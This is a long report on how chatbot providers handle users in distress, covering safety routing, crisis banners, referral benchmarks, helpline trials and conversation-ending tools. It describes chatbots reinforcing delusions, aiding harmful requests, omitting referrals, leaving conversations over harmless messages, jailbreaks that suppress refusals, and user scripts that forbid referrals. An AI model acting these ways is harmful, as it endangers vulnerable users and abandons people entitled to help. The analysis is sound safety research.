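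Forty-eight exchanges from one person can't show how often this happened to others, and a single pair of messages can't rule out another cause. Still, a user who is pleased with a summary doesn't seem acutely distressed, so that switch was a false alarm if it was a response to danger. It is easier to defend as a response to drift, since Lu and colleagues linked drift to questions about a model's inner life. OpenAI never said whether the router was meant to respond to danger or to drift. Turley compared it to sending hard questions to a reasoning model and said the aim was to keep replies in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

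A single false alarm does limited harm. The user gets a reply in an unexpected, perhaps more guarded voice but keeps the chat and its history, so a fairly weak flag can justify switching models. The harm adds up, though, for users whose ordinary way of talking sets off the router, as Lex's may.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT names the active model when asked, but people in distress are unlikely to think of asking. The router also assesses the question separately, as a new message. If a user receives an oddly formal reply and asks "which model is this?", the original model might be the one answering, and it would name itself instead of the model that wrote the formal reply. A label on each reply avoids this problem. The Decoder had reported in August 2025 that users could see which model wrote a reply by hovering over the Regenerate button.

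A label showing which model is answering only helps if it is accurate. In August 2026, users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), complained that a smaller model was answering while the label still named the one they had selected. OpenAI replied that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, and declined to give details. The dispute gives users a reason to doubt what ChatGPT tells them about a safety switch, although it had nothing to do with distress.

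Open disclosure can also hurt users. Lex objected that, by citing acute distress as the reason, OpenAI was implicitly treating everyone it rerouted as a possible crisis case. The pleased user above would take a notice reading "a model trained for sensitive topics wrote this reply" to mean that the system had found something wrong with them. Neutral wording, such as only the model's name, would probably hurt less.

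### Whether a change of voice can hurt

If the provider switches models when someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks first mentions suicide, the reply may sound like somebody else. The person could take this as a punishment for speaking up and not mention suicide again, and the provider would then lose the warning signs it most needs. The risk is probably greatest for people who are strongly attached to a particular model, who are also the most likely to need the switch.

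Switching models could also help. The familiar model may be encouraging the user to cut off their friends, and a change of tone could weaken its influence. OpenAI's clinicians preferred the updated model's replies to GPT-4o's on emotional reliance, but they judged them as outside readers with no attachment to the old model. OpenAI doesn't report how users reacted.

The direct evidence that switching models causes harm consists mostly of complaints. When GPT-5 launched, users attached to GPT-4o called the new model cold, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI responded by making GPT-5's tone warmer. These complaints show that people notice and dislike a change of voice, but not that the change makes anyone less safe. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, the messages written by simulated users gave no clue to whether a handoff had happened, but simulated users aren't attached to the model they were talking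 to. No public trial has tested whether switching causes harm, but a provider could run one by randomly assigning flagged conversations to a switch or no switch, then checking whether users kept talking, mentioned their distress again or followed a link to help.

Switching message by message makes the problem worse because the voice can change back. Suppose the router flags a share $f$ of the messages in an emotional conversation, independently of one another. Two neighboring replies then come from different models with probability $2f(1-f)$, so a conversation of $n$ messages has on average

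$$2(n-1)f(1-f)$$

changes of voice. With $f = 0.3$ and 50 messages, that is about 21. Real flags cluster, so the true number would be lower, but even five changes in an evening could be unsettling. A provider could avoid most of them by keeping the safer model until several messages in a row had scored well below the threshold. This would also address the problem of inherited style, at the price of a longer interruption after each false alarm.

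The other remedy is to make the models sound alike. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had brought the tone of ChatGPT's fast and reasoning modes closer together, so that moving between them would feel like getting a more thorough answer from the same assistant. OpenAI presented this as a general improvement, but the change should also make switching models for safety reasons less jarring.

### Safety routing by December 2026

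The general router has largely disappeared since 2025. OpenAI stopped automatically moving harder questions to a reasoning model for users on its free and cheapest plans, according to a note of 11 December 2025 quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the center of the dispute, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, automatic switching to reasoning also ended for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September, though ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

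It is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models automatically for safety. In mid-October, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still mentioned this switching. The early December version doesn't, though OpenAI may simply have shortened the page. For business and university customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* says that legacy models may still route requests for safety, which hints that the newest models handle such requests directly. The most likely reading is that safety routing remains for at least some older models. OpenAI doesn't say which model now receives the routed messages or what triggers the switch.

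No other large developer appears to have announced this kind of routing for distressed users. In Claude, for example, the same model keeps answering after a crisis banner appears or a classifier triggers a reminder.

OpenAI's retreat from routing makes sense if its default models have improved. Willison, in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, noted that from November 2025 the fast model could decide when to reason before replying, which removed one reason to call in another model. By May 2026, OpenAI was training ChatGPT itself to connect warning signs across a conversation. If one model handles distress better and is no worse at anything else, a provider should give it to everyone, which also protects users the monitor misses.

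A router is still worth having when the safer model is slower, more expensive or less pleasant to talk to. A companion app with an affectionate persona is the obvious case. Its users would object if the safer model answered everything, but they would also be the quickest to notice a switch.

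## Showing crisis resources

A crisis referral gives the user somewhere else to turn, whereas steering, resets and routing all try to improve the assistant's next reply. The referral is usually a helpline number or a link to a text or chat service. It is appropriate when the monitor flags danger to the user, and even a fairly weak flag can justify it because an unneeded link does so little harm.

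### In the reply or in a panel

Some referrals appear in the model's reply because the developer has trained or instructed it to give one when a user mentions suicide. Others appear in a panel that the app displays, such as a "Help is available" banner, when a classifier flags the conversation. Staff write the panel in advance, so its wording doesn't depend on the model.

A model can fit its referral to the conversation, for example by suggesting texting to someone who has said their parents are in the next room, or by reminding a user of the sister they mentioned an hour ago. But it can also leave the referral out or get the details wrong. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes tests by RAND researchers in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated US hotline number instead of 988, the current Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.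 A panel avoids that mistake as long as somebody keeps its numbers up to date, but it won't appear if the classifier doesn't flag the conversation.

A drifted model could stop referring people to crisis resources, because it writes its referrals from the same context that may have made it drift. Users also sometimes turn referrals off deliberately. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside describes scripts that people with suicidal thoughts share online. The scripts tell a chatbot to play a therapist called Harry and never to send the user to a professional. A classifier that runs outside the model doesn't follow the user's instructions, so it can still trigger a panel of crisis resources.

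Crisis resources have to match the user's country, whether the app or the model provides them, since someone in Warsaw can't use 988. An app can often infer the country from the user's account or connection, but the model may know only what the user has typed.

The large developers seem to use both. OpenAI said in an August 2025 post on people in crisis that it trains ChatGPT to give 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an international helpline directory elsewhere, and its health product also has a banner. In a statement quoted by Northeastern University, Anthropic wrote that it has trained Claude to handle distress with care and has measures that connect users with crisis resources. One of these is a classifier-triggered banner with helplines from ThroughLine, which keeps a checked list for more than 170 countries. Google says Gemini gives users contact details for support services,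 according to RBC-Ukraine's *Провал захисту ШІ*. Character.AI announced a pop-up in October 2024 that points users to the US lifeline when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm, but a list of phrases will miss people who only hint. None of the four companies seems to have published how often its panel appears when it should.

### Referrals that go missing after the model spots the crisis

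*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, is the most detailed test of written referrals. It tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. There was a single message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the rest. A language model drafted a checklist for each conversation, and clinicians then heavily rewrote the checklists. Some of the 6,901 items were about recognizing the crisis and others were about resources, such as naming a particular crisis service.

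Three language models judged whether each reply met each item and decided by majority. On a sample that clinicians also labeled, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with the clinicians was 0.73, a little higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another (0.64).

The main result is a conditional rate,

$$G = P(\text{missed a resource item} \mid \text{met every recognition item}).$$

Across all models, $G$ was 35.3% (12,824 of 36,337 scored conversations). The strongest model missed a resource item in 15.9% of the crises it recognized, and the weakest missed one in 69.6%.

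Most of the 35% are incomplete or generic referrals, which matter less than offering no referral. TIME, which first reported the study, used the headline *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), and UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* overstated the finding by taking the 35% to mean that the chatbots had offered no useful resources. Rein and colleagues examined what the models offered in 200 of the conversations with a missed item. The model gave some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. Only 5.5% had no route, so a model that recognized the crisis offered no way to reach a person about 2% of the time (0.353 × 0.055). However, these rates leave out every conversation in which the model failed to recognize the crisis fully, and referrals were probably worse in those.

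The judges scored only the last reply. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, the model had offered a route to help earlier but did not repeat it in that reply. It is debatable whether this counts as a failure, because someone who got a number two messages ago can scroll up, and a model that repeats it every time would soon be tiresome. A panel that stays on screen avoids the problem by keeping the number visible while the model talks about something else.

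The models' overall scores were about the same for users who were planning to harm themselves (70.0%) and users already acting on it (71.9%). The models scored lower in conversations with several messages than on single messages (68.5% against 74.2%), though the longer conversations may have been harder. The checklists also reward longer replies, and the top model's typical reply was 747 words, more than twice the median.

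Rein's team then asked the models to choose, blind, between a reply of their own that had missed an item and one that met it. Of the lost points, 85% came from items that a model could apply correctly when shown the wording but didn't favor when asked only to pick the better message. On resource items, the models gave written reasons that defended the omission outright in 39.4% of cases. The study doesn't settle who was right, and a crisis counselor might sometimes agree with the models. But the results suggest that better recognition alone won't produce more referrals. Showing a panel doesn't depend on whether the model thinks a referral would help.

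Scores are even lower on stricter or narrower tests. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4.

### Apps sold as mental health support

In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 29 apps that advertise mental health support. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* summarizes the study. The researchers wrote messages based on the Columbia scale, a standard questionnaire for suicide risk, and sent them in order of rising danger, from low mood to an immediate intention to act. To count as adequate, an app had to react consistently, give the correct emergency number, recommend a specialist and be clear about its own limits.

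*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* tested 29 apps, and none met its full standard. Fifteen (51.72%) met a looser one, and 14 (48.28%) were inadequate. Failure to give emergency contacts was among the most common problems. Most apps gave US numbers unless the researchers told them where the user was, and even then only just over half gave the right one. The study is more than a year old and models have improved, but giving a number for the right country has little to do with how capable the model is. An app that looks up the user's country in a maintained list will give the right number with any model.

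DistressBench can't show how common the problem is today, because its checklists assume that the user is in the United States.

### A banner that appeared in 4 of 14 cases

A fixed panel can help only if it appears when it is needed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched that January. Most of the study was about physical illness, but it included 14 short cases of patients with suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether relatives played the problem down, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for a total of 224 replies.

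The banner linking to 988 appeared in 4 of the 14 cases. It did not appear in any version of the other 10, so 160 replies about suicidal thoughts came without it.

The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a suicide method than for patients who had, although clinicians treat having a method in mind as a sign of greater danger. Across the three scenarios in which the patient had thought of a method, only one of six cases triggered the banner. One patient was a 27-year-old man who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a specific method in mind. The banner appeared 16 times out of 16 when the message described only his symptoms, but 0 times out of 16 when the researchers added normal lab results.

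No one outside OpenAI knows why the lab results mattered. Perhaps they made the message look like a routine medical question, much as long stretches of harmless text diluted the scores of some Gemini probes. If so, a panel would be least reliable for people who mention suicide in the middle of something else, and many people in long conversations will mention it that way.

ChatGPT's written advice held up better than the banner. With or without lab results, it always told the man to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. The prompt made it choose one of four urgency levels, though, so an ordinary chat might have gone differently. OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect typical use and that it keeps updating the model, according to Medical Brief. Fourteen cases are also too few to estimate a general failure rate. But the banner going from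 16 out of 16 to 0 out of 16 because of normal blood tests is a clear fault, even if the study didn't reflect typical use.

Rein and colleagues found a filter with a similar fault. One model, as its provider served it, returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, so those users would have received neither a reply nor a crisis line number. The rate was 34.2% in a category about escalating agitation, compared with 0.8% in conversations about planning a suicide.

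### What people do with a helpline number

Showing a number helps only if some people use it who otherwise wouldn't have sought help, and if using it does them good. Write $u_1$ for the share of users in danger who contact a service after seeing a referral, $u_0$ for the share who would have done so anyway, and $b$ for the average benefit of contact. The benefit of a correct flag in the earlier cost rule is then

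$$B = (u_1 - u_0)\,b.$$

The tests above measure none of these. The closest evidence on use comes from Koko, a peer-support platform on messaging apps. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), studied 1,580 users whose posts Koko had flagged as a possible crisis. Classifiers labeled posts automatically when their confidence was at least 95%, and three trained moderators reviewed the rest. All flagged users saw a list of services suited to their country and problem.

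Half of the users then carried on as normal. Koko asked the other half how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for holding back:

- they just wanted to chat (53.1%)
- they didn't want anyone to call the police (42.5%)
- their thoughts felt too intense (30.7%)
- they didn't trust professionals (19.7%)
- they had no phone (13.7%)

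Users who tapped a reason saw a few sympathetic sentences that corrected a misconception. For example, someone afraid of the police read that less than 1% of helpline calls lead to an emergency visit.

Among users who answered when Koko followed up several hours later, 48.9% of those who got the extra step said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. That is one more person for every 11 who got the extra step. But only 41.3% of users answered. If everyone who didn't answer had not used a crisis service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23. The answers are also self-reported, and Morris co-founded Koko.

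The trial's results on false alarms are somewhat reassuring. About a third of the flagged users said they weren't in crisis, either because Koko had misread them or because they were writing about somebody else. Among those who said Koko had misread them and later answered the follow-up, 40.7% reported using a crisis service, roughly the same as everyone else. Some had probably denied a real crisis, so a flag isn't necessarily wrong just because the user dismisses the panel.

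The 113 suicide prevention helpline in the Netherlands found that tailoring a message to people's reasons for not getting in touch had no effect on immediate use. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 1,222 people who had scored high on an online test for suicidal thoughts and didn't plan to contact the helpline. One group read a message that addressed their own reason for not getting in touch, with quotes from counselors and a past user, while the other read general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked the link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message did raise people's stated likelihood of getting in touch later, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

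This trial recorded clicks instead of asking people what they had done, so its result is stronger evidence than Koko's of what people do straight away. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the test go on to the helpline's contact page. In the trial, about a third of each group did, even though the trial had excluded the people most likely to get in touch. Both groups ended on a page with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Having to choose between them may have mattered more than the text on the page, although people who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to click.

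*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias et al., 2023) reports a later trial with Koko on people whom social media platforms had flagged. One group got the 988 number and the other got a one-minute interactive exercise. Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen by about a third of a standard deviation more in the exercise group. In the exercise group, 78.0% said they had used the resources Koko gave them, compared with 38.6% of those who got only the number. The question was about whatever each person had received, so this doesn't show that twice as many people called a helpline.

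Koko ran that trial without asking users for informed consent. Experts consulted by the news site Motherboard, in an article quoted on downes.ca, called this "distasteful" or worse. Morris argued that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part. A chatbot company that wants to test its panels on people in danger will face the same objection from critics.

These trials compared one way of offering help with another. None had a group that saw no referral, so none measured $u_1 - u_0$. They also didn't measure self-harm or deaths, which would take far larger samples and months of follow-up. Showing a crisis line's number could plausibly save lives, but no trial has shown that it does so in chatbots. Crisis Text Line, a US text service, has told TIME that people now contact it after hearing about it from a chatbot, and that nobody yet knows how well such referrals work.

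Many people in trouble would also rather turn to someone other than a crisis line. In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 72.6% of adults who had been through a crisis in the past year sought help. Of those, 53.2% went to a health care provider, 39.8% went to family and friends, and 17.5% contacted 988 (about 13% of everyone with a crisis). A panel that also offers to help write a message to a friend would probably suit more readers than a phone number alone.

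### When a referral feels like a dismissal

People who open up to a chatbot and get a hotline number back may conclude that it wants to be rid of them. This objection is serious, because more than half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat. It's strongest when the reply is only a referral. A chatbot that gives a stock sentence about professional help and then refuses to continue is telling the person that the subject is closed.

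A referral doesn't have to end the conversation. Whiteside suggests that a chatbot tell someone in acute danger that it will help them through the next ten minutes, offer to connect them with 988, and share ways to calm down while they're on the line. She wants it to push harder for human contact as distress rises. For someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go, the chatbot could ask what has happened and mention 988 once.

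A panel makes this easier because the model can use its whole reply to address what the person said. But the panel can feel cold, especially if it reappears with every message. Showing it once and then shrinking it to a small link that stays in view would probably avoid most of the irritation. Koko's users don't seem to have minded the extra questions. About three quarters rated its help as good, with no reliable difference between the groups, although the users who felt brushed off may have been the ones who didn't give a rating.

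### A helpline number beside a harmful reply

Showing a user crisis resources does nothing to correct the model. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the leading models now encourage suicide or reinforce delusions far less often than earlier ones. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. RBC-Ukraine adds that a single reply could both give a helpline number and carry out the harmful request. A test that checks only for the number would pass that reply.

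Delusions are harder still, because the user may never say anything that triggers the crisis panel. Suppose a user believes that their neighbors are broadcasting their thoughts, and the chatbot agrees. A classifier for suicide risk has nothing to flag, because the user hasn't mentioned suicide. Even if a panel did appear, the user might not think it applied to them, since they believe the problem is the neighbors. The chatbot would keep agreeing either way. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before, but they still have a troubling blind spot*, earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of Transluce's simulated chats. When a monitor flags a conversation like this, the provider has to change how the model responds, and a helpline can at most supplement that change.

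### Legal duties to refer

At least two US states now require chatbot companies to have a crisis protocol, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026). California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which might include general assistants. Operators may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm. Operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites. People injured by a violation can sue for damages.

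New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either.

Neither law sets a minimum recall for the detector, so a banner that appeared in 4 of 14 cases wouldn't automatically violate them, though a court might find such a protocol inadequate. Both laws require a referral only when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so neither requires one for the user with the neighbors.

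From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These will be the first public counts of how often companion chatbots refer people to a helpline. The counts won't show how many users followed the link, and an operator could raise its total by lowering the classifier's threshold.

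## Ending the conversation

A provider can also close a conversation so that the user can't send another message in it. Steering, resets, routing and crisis panels all leave the conversation open, so if one of them fails, the user keeps talking to a model that is still going wrong. Closing the conversation reliably stops this, but only in that conversation, and it takes the assistant away from someone who may have been relying on it.

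### Endings imposed by a monitor and endings chosen by the model

In an imposed ending, a monitor outside the model flags the conversation and the software closes it, regardless of what the model would have written next. In a chosen ending, the developer gives the model a command that closes the chat, and the model chooses when to use it.

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) report in *The LLM Has Left The Chat* that an automated classifier could end a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and that the chatbot was also instructed to end the conversation itself when it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Users complained that conversations ended far too often. Ensign and colleagues suspect this was because Microsoft used endings mainly to avoid controversial output, a goal that encourages a low threshold for ending conversations.

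If the system ends a conversation whenever the monitor flags it, many of those endings will be false alarms, because monitors have poor precision for rare events. Letting the model decide when to end a conversation relies on the model's judgment, and the model may be what has gone wrong.

### Claude's conversation-ending tool

Claude is the best-documented case of a chatbot that can choose to end a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (15 August 2025) introduced this feature for those two models in the consumer app. Its main purpose was to protect model welfare, meaning any interests a model might have that people could harm. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has such interests and described the feature as a precaution that was easy to take and also had some relevance to safety.

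Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4's preferences before releasing it. The model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed what looked like distress when real users wanted harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. This happened mostly when users persisted after Claude had refused several times and tried to change the subject.

The rules follow from those findings. Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not end a chat when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions Ensign and colleagues found attached to the tool are a little stricter than the post. They forbid using the tool in any case of potential self-harm or mental health crisis, imminent or not, and require an explicit warning beforehand. If the user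 asks to end the chat, Claude must also check that they understand this is permanent.

Endings under these rules should be rare. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its journalist tried to provoke one, but Claude kept chatting.

The tool was not built to respond to drift, and its rules exclude most of the conversations that drift monitoring is meant to catch. When Claude and a user agree more and more warmly that the user has made a historic discovery, there is no abuse and Claude has refused nothing. If the user is in danger, the crisis exception prevents Claude from ending the conversation. A provider that wanted to end drifting conversations would have to write different rules.

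### How the rules have changed

Anthropic's published instructions on when Claude may end a conversation have shifted back and forth since 2025. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by Willison (2025), allowed Claude to insist on kindness from a rude user. The prompt for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, went further, allowing Claude to end a conversation "when being mistreated", after a single warning. This seems a lower bar than the "rare, extreme cases" of the original announcement.

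Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German page for the September prompt, doesn't mention the tool for ending conversations. It instructs Claude to stay steady and helpful with an abusive user without becoming submissive. The tool apparently still existed, though. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about it, and the model described rules for several attempts at redirection, a clear warning, and a confirmation step when the user asks to end the conversation. It said these rules were in a part of its instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish.

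This account is probably right because it matches the 2025 rules closely, though a model can be wrong about its own instructions. It also means that a tool's absence from a published prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention the tool in its passage on abusive users either, but Opus 5 may still have it. Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, says only that "some Claude models" can end conversations with abusive users. It is unclear whether these include the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

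### What closing a thread stops

When Claude ends a chat, the user can't send any more messages in that thread. Their other conversations are unaffected, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the closed thread and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic allows this so that users don't lose long conversations they care about.

Starting a new chat works like a full reset for drift, but editing a message keeps everything before it. Suppose the model began to drift at turn 12 and the conversation was ended at turn 30. If the user rewrites message 30, the model still processes the 29 earlier turns, 18 of them drifted. To escape the drift, the user would have to branch from before turn 12, but they have no reason to, because the conversation seemed to them to be going well until it was cut off.

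If the drift comes from the user's messages, it will probably recur in a new chat, as it would after a reset, if the user resumes the same subject in the same tone. Claude's optional memory features can also bring material from past chats into the new one. The new chat may lack the warning signs that the old one contained.

A provider can make it harder for a user to resume chatting after the model ends a conversation. Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, lets the model block a user from all chats, either permanently or for a period it chooses. Ensign and colleagues note that permanent blocks tend to follow only abuse or serious violations of the terms. Longer blocks do more harm when the flag was wrong. Even an account ban can fail, since the attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second account.

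The ease of starting again raises the standard of evidence that an ending needs. Let $b$ be the benefit if a correct ending really does interrupt the drift, $s$ the probability that it does, and $C$ the cost of ending a harmless conversation. The earlier rule for acting on a flag then becomes

$$q > \frac{C}{s\,b + C},$$

where $q$ is again the probability that the flag is right. With invented values of $b = 10$ and $C = 2$, an ending that always worked would need a flag with a 17% chance of being right. If four users in five simply carried on elsewhere, so that $s = 0.2$, the flag would need to be right half the time. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often users start again after an ending, and a provider should measure this before using endings against drift.

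### Experiments with models that can leave

Ensign and colleagues studied what models do when they can leave a conversation, which the paper calls bailing. They compared three methods:

- a tool that the model can call to end the chat
- a set phrase that ends the chat if the model writes it
- a question, temporarily inserted after a reply, that asks the model whether it wants to continue or leave.

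Researchers had three open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, continue real ChatGPT conversations from two public collections by responding to each user message in turn. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers think these figures are too high because the inserted question produced an estimated 22% false positives, and because the conversations contained another model's replies, which raised the rate of leaving by up to four times in a separate test. After correcting for both, they estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

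That range is still wide: a product would lose anywhere from about one conversation in 1,700 to one in 14. A provider that wants to add an exit to its chatbot therefore has to test its own model with the exact method and wording it plans to use, because it can't assume that the model will use the exit sparingly.

The team also built BailBench, a set of 1,630 single messages of the kinds that had led some models to leave conversations, and sampled ten outputs per message from a much wider range of models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. About 90% of the messages are harmful requests, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would leave ordinary chats.

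The reasons models left conversations are more worrying than how often they left. Some reasons were appropriate, such as abuse and harmful requests. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, also left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, apparently because it could no longer be relied on to give accurate information. Models left over normal bodily functions, messages in capital letters and a discussion of writer's block. They also left when users raised mental health concerns, and Qwen's stated reason was that it had difficulty with the emotional topic. Models' explanations of their own behavior are unreliable, but the behavior alone justifies a crisis exception like Anthropic's, because without one a model may end conversations with the people who most need an answer.

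### Leaving is different from refusing

A model that refuses a request can still receive the next message, while a model that leaves the conversation receives no more. The two behaviors overlapped only partially. In the real conversations, models left without refusing in 0% to 13% of cases. Across many models, the refusal rate on BailBench didn't seem to predict the rate of leaving, though the statistical tests of this were inconclusive.

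Jailbreaks separated refusing from leaving more clearly. On two small Qwen models, they made the model refuse less often, as intended, but tended to make it leave more often. The rate of leaving without refusing rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%. In another test, on versions of Qwen3-8B altered to suppress refusals, leaving without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%, though only with some versions and some methods.

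This is a hopeful result, because it suggests that an exit can still work after refusals have stopped working. The 34% is an approximation, though. With the tool or the phrase, a model often writes nothing except its exit, so nobody can see whether it would have refused. Ensign and colleagues therefore measured refusals separately and, for each prompt, multiplied

$$P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{leave}).$$

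Multiplying the rates is correct only if refusing and leaving are independent for a given prompt. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time, the product is 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0%, if it leaves exactly when it would have refused, to 50%, if it leaves only when it would not have refused.

### Whether a drifted model can judge when to stop

Jailbreaks are sudden and hostile, and a model that drifts slowly into agreement may behave quite differently from a jailbroken one. Ensign's team didn't test slow drift. Apart from the real conversations, their tests had at most two or three user messages, and they say drift over long contexts could change when models leave a conversation.

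A drifted model may not end the conversation at the right time, because it decides from the same context that made it drift. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a Qwen model promised to stay with a traumatized user forever, so it would have broken character if it ended the conversation. Drift could also make a model leave needlessly. For example, a model playing a wounded lover might end the chat out of apparent hurt when the user has done nothing wrong.

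The cross-model result shows that earlier replies can affect whether a model leaves a conversation. Other models left more often when the context contained GPT-4's stock apology for not being able to help, or GPT-3.5's more varied replies, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. Nobody knows whether fifty affectionate replies would make a model more or less likely to leave.

In long conversations, where drift is most likely, a model may also forget that it can leave. Ensign and colleagues list this as a drawback of both the tool and the phrase, which depend on instructions given at the start. The inserted question avoids this problem because the model reads it immediately before deciding, but asking it after every reply would add a lot of computation.

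Asking the question only after the monitor raises a flag could reduce that overhead. But the model would still be judging from a drifted context, and the order of the options can strongly affect its answer. Putting the question to a separate model that reads the transcript would be better. This amounts to the slower second check described earlier. Anthropic already sends Claude reminders when a classifier fires, but none of the reminders it lists is about ending the chat.

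### Ending a conversation with someone in crisis

The sharpest dispute is over whether to end conversations with users who talk about suicide. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up.

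The parents repeated the demand in October, in the *First Amended Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025). In the final list of demands, it covers discussion of methods, but in an earlier paragraph they ask for termination "for self-harm content", which could include someone who says they used to hurt themselves and wants to talk about it.

The parents base their argument partly on OpenAI's own rules. The May 2024 Model Spec told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" on mental health topics, and the February 2025 version strengthened this to "never". The parents argue that this kept their son talking when the safest response would have been to end the exchange and direct him to real help. They contrast these rules with OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, but the passage they quote told the model to refuse with a line such as "I can't answer that", not to end the conversation.

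The parents have a stronger argument about the harm an open chat can do. They say ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information and encouragement over a long period. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Even if that count is right, a referral doesn't cancel harmful advice elsewhere in the chat. Closing the thread would at least have prevented further advice there.

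How much an automatic ending would have achieved depends on the monitor and on what he did next. OpenAI's systems classed 377 of the messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025), so there were many chances to act. But his parents also say that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the final image he uploaded a self-harm risk of 0%, Courthouse News reported, so that score would not have triggered an ending on the last day. He could also have opened a new chat after each ending. That might have been somewhat safer, since models in *DelusionEval* discouraged self-harm more reliably when the conversation history was shorter, but it would also have hidden the pattern that made his messages so alarming.

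Automatic endings can feel like abandonment. Someone who has told nobody else might take a closed window as proof that talking is pointless. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside advises that a chatbot stay with a person in acute danger while they contact a crisis service. She wasn't writing about automatic endings, but that advice is hard to follow if the software closes the chat when the danger becomes clear. Many people also come for the conversation itself, as many of the reluctant users in the Koko trial did.

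Anthropic's crisis exception favors staying in the conversation. Its current guidance, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (November 2026), tells Claude to put the person's wellbeing ahead of the task, express its concern directly and offer resources. The assistant can stay without trying to keep the user there. The Fable 5 prompt told Claude never to ask anyone to keep talking to it.

The two sides disagree about whether the benefit of a correct ending, $b$ in the earlier rule, is positive. If ending the conversation does a person in danger net harm, $b$ is negative and no level of precision can justify ending it, because even a perfect monitor would only identify people whom the ending would hurt. The trials of crisis referrals don't settle this, since none of them involved cutting anyone off.

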